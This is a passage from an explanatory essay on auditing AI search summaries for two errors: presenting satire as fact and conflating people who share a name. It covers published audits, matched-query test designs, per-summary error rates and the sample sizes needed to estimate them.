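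The toolkit that the EBU and BBC published with the report comes closer to a suitable classification. It has a category for unsuitable kinds of source, with satirical websites as the example, and another for misrepresented entities. In an example of the second, ChatGPT answered a question about renaming the Gulf of Mexico as if it concerned the Persian Gulf. ChatGPT confused two places with partly similar names, but the same category could include confusion between people with the same name. The audit's main results are for broader criteria, so they don't show how common either problem was.

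The share of answers with a significant problem ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another. Differences in language and available sources probably explain some of this range, but the EBU acknowledges that differences between evaluators may also have contributed.

The third audit compared answers with known facts. At the request of The New York Times, the AI company Oumi searched Google for questions from SimpleQA, a set of more than 4,000 difficult factual questions with reference answers. According to Search Engine Land, AI Overviews answered 85% correctly in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026. But only 39% of the February overviews were both correct and fully supported by their citations. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that, among correct answers, the share not fully supported by their citations rose from 37% to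 56% between the rounds.

Oumi found that citations supported 67% of individual claims, compared with 89% in the audit by Xu and colleagues. Oumi compared claims with the passages that Google's links pointed to, while Xu and colleagues used the full text of the cited articles. A claim supported elsewhere on the page would pass only the full-text check. The questions and judging models also differed, so the two figures don't show that overviews became more faithful.

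Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't represent what people search for. It prefers a corrected version with about a quarter of the questions, although Oumi notes that Gemini models' scores on the two sets differ by no more than about three points. Google's second objection is stronger, since few people type difficult quiz questions into a search engine.

Oumi's account doesn't mention satire or namesakes either. Its method could catch some of these errors, because a joke given as the answer wouldn't match the reference answer. But it marks only the answer to the question. If someone asked where the dentist Dora Tanswick works, an overview that correctly named Eastmere and then wrongly attributed the fraud to her would count as correct. The method also uses questions with settled answers, which excludes most data voids.

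### A test for both errors

A better test would compare queries that are alike except for the feature that causes the error.

For satire, the tester would pair each satirical page with a sincere page on a similar subject from a similar kind of site, and write a query in the same form for each. "Do I need a wheelbarrow licence in Eastmere" might go with "do I need a skip permit in Eastmere", if the council does require one. The satirical pages should include articles from famous humour sites, but also copies of satire on serious websites, April Fools' stories labelled as such, and jokes in forum threads.

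To test for name confusion, the tester would pair someone who has a namesake with someone who has a unique name, a similar job and about as much written about them. Asking the same question about both, such as whether they have a criminal conviction, shows how much the shared name matters. If summaries falsely accused people with unique names just as often, the cause would be invention rather than conflation. Some queries should contain only the name, and others should add a job or town. The pairs should include both famous and obscure namesakes, and the test shouldn't assume that summaries always describe the more famous person. When the models in Chiang and Lee's experiment wrote about only one of several possible people, they chose the one with the most-viewed Wikipedia page only 45% to 55% of the time.

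An outside tester can't choose which pages Google retrieves and has to work with pages that already exist. Publishing false pages, as Germain did in the hot-dog experiment, gives more control but leaves falsehoods online for other systems to repeat. A search company could avoid this by testing invented pages on a private copy of its system, changing only the tone or only a name to see whether the answer changes.

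Before collecting any summaries, the tester should establish whether each author was serious and whom each page is about. The best evidence of whether an author was serious is the author's word or the site's label, and some irony benchmarks also take their labels from the writers. Dates, places and relatives can identify the person. The tester should leave doubtful pages out of the main results.

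Judges would then read each whole summary, beside the original pages as a visitor would see them, and answer three separate questions about each claim:

| Claim in the summary | Does a cited page contain it? | Is it sincere, or does the summary say it is a joke? | Is it about the person or place the reader will think of? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dora Tanswick is a dentist in Eastmere | Yes | Yes | Yes | Correct use of the source |
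| Eastmere residents need a wheelbarrow licence | Yes | No | Yes | Literal reading |
| A humour site joked that Eastmere residents need a wheelbarrow licence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Correct use of the source |
| She (the dentist) pleaded guilty to fraud | Yes | Yes | No | Conflation |
| She trained in Port Hallam | No | Not applicable | Not applicable | Unsupported |

Separate answers show what went wrong, and so which remedy might help. A single rating for accuracy would treat the last two rows alike.

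A language model could judge the summaries first, but human reviewers should check every error it flags, because many of the flags will be false when errors are rare. They should also read a random sample of the summaries it passes, since D-FActScore's automatic version missed many of the same-name mix-ups that human reviewers found.

### Three rates

The results can be expressed as three rates:

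literal-reading rate = summaries that present a joke as fact / all summaries shown for the satire queries

conflation rate = summaries that attach a namesake's details to someone else / all summaries shown for the shared-name queries

needless-abstention rate = answerable queries that get no answer / all answerable queries

These rates are calculated per summary, not per claim. An overview in the audit by Xu and colleagues contained about 13 claims on average, so a false claim that someone was convicted of a crime would make up less than 8% of the claims in a typical summary, but it could still lead to that person losing a job.

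A query is answerable if a reliable page answers it and is clearly about the right person or place. Examples are the skip permit query and "Dora Tanswick dentist Eastmere opening hours", if her practice publishes them. The third rate is necessary because a product could avoid misreading satire by never showing a summary. A summary that calls a true report satire, as Google's did with DOGE, is a wrong answer and belongs in a separate count.

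Google shows no overview for many ordinary queries, so a missing summary isn't always a sign of caution. The tester should therefore report missing summaries separately from summaries that leave out the answer. A company testing a remedy will learn the most from how each figure changes after it introduces the remedy.

### How many queries it takes

The usual formula for the number of independent observations needed to estimate a rate p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, is:

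n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

Estimating an error rate of about 1% to within 0.5 percentage points, at 95% confidence, requires a sample of 1.96² × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.005², or about 1,520.

| Expected error rate | Margin | Summaries needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 point | 1,825 |
| 1% | 0.5 points | 1,520 |
| 1% | 0.2 points | 9,510 |
| 0.1% | 0.05 points | 15,350 |

Each error needs its own sample of 1,520 summaries, so measuring both at the 1% level takes about 3,040 summaries, plus the matched queries. This will require more searches than summaries, since not every search produces one. In the audit by Xu and colleagues, summaries appeared for 65% of questions and 13.7% of all queries. Each sample would take about 2,340 queries at the 65% rate and about 11,100 at the 13.7% rate.

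At an error rate of 1%, a sample of 1,520 would contain only about 15 errors, and the formula is a little inaccurate with so few. The Wilson interval, a more accurate calculation, gives a range of about 0.6% to 1.6%. Even if the sample contained no errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.2%.

Showing that a fix works takes more data than measuring a single error rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 1% to 0.5%, a company would need to check roughly 4,700 summaries before the change and 4,700 after it.

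### Ordinary searches and hard cases

A random sample of real searches shows what users encounter but contains very few relevant cases. Suppose one search in 1,000 retrieves a joke and the product presents 20% of those jokes as fact. The error would then occur in one search in 5,000, and a random sample of 1,520 searches would most likely contain none.

A set of hard cases, such as the matched queries above, would find many errors and show which remedies help. Its error rate would be 20%, however, and a headline that one answer in five repeats a joke would badly mislead people about ordinary use. The two kinds of sample can be combined:

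overall rate = Σ (share of real searches of each type × error rate for that type)

The types might include questions answered only by satire, searches for a name shared with a celebrity, and searches for a name shared by private individuals. Researchers can use the hard cases to measure the error rate for each type, and a large sample of real searches to estimate what share of searches each type makes up. Names should be easier to study this way than satire because more than a tenth of searches include a name, though only some of those names will cause confusion.

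Outsiders have trouble estimating the shares. Xu and colleagues used Google's public list of trending searches, and just over half of their queries were about sport. They acknowledge that the list may under-represent rarer searches, which are the most likely to involve a data void or a private person's name. Search companies have the full record and could publish the shares without releasing anyone's searches.

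### Answers that change from day to day

Checking each query once isn't enough, because the answers change. Xu and colleagues compared 17,867 pairs of observations of the same query on different days. Google made the same decision about whether to show an overview in 95.9% of the pairs. But when it showed one both times, the text was identical in only 0.06% of cases and the set of cited pages in only 0.24%. The average overlap between the two sets of citations (Jaccard similarity) was 0.16.

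Trending searches often follow fast-moving news, so these figures probably overstate the changes for a question about rocks or wheelbarrows. Two differently worded overviews may also contain the same mistake. Even so, failing to reproduce an error the next day doesn't show that the company fixed it.

The tester should repeat each query on several days and report both the share of summaries with an error and the share of queries that produced an error at least once. If a query produces an error one time in five, a single check has a 20% chance of finding it, and five independent checks have a 67% chance.

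Repeated searches do not replace different queries, however. Asking 152 questions ten times gives 1,520 summaries, but those for the same question will tend to be right or wrong together. The effective sample size is:

effective size = number of summaries / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of repeats and r is the correlation between results for the same query. With ten repeats and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,520 summaries provide only as much information as about 276 independent ones. Giving every query the same total weight, as Xu and colleagues did in one of their checks, stops frequently repeated queries from dominating the result.

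The tester also has to save the cited pages at the same time as the summary. In the audit by Xu and colleagues, only 48% of claims about climate topics appeared to have support, mainly because weather pages had changed before the software collected them. A satirist may also label a joke as satire after it spreads, and a judge who saw only the later version would wrongly conclude that the search system had ignored the label.
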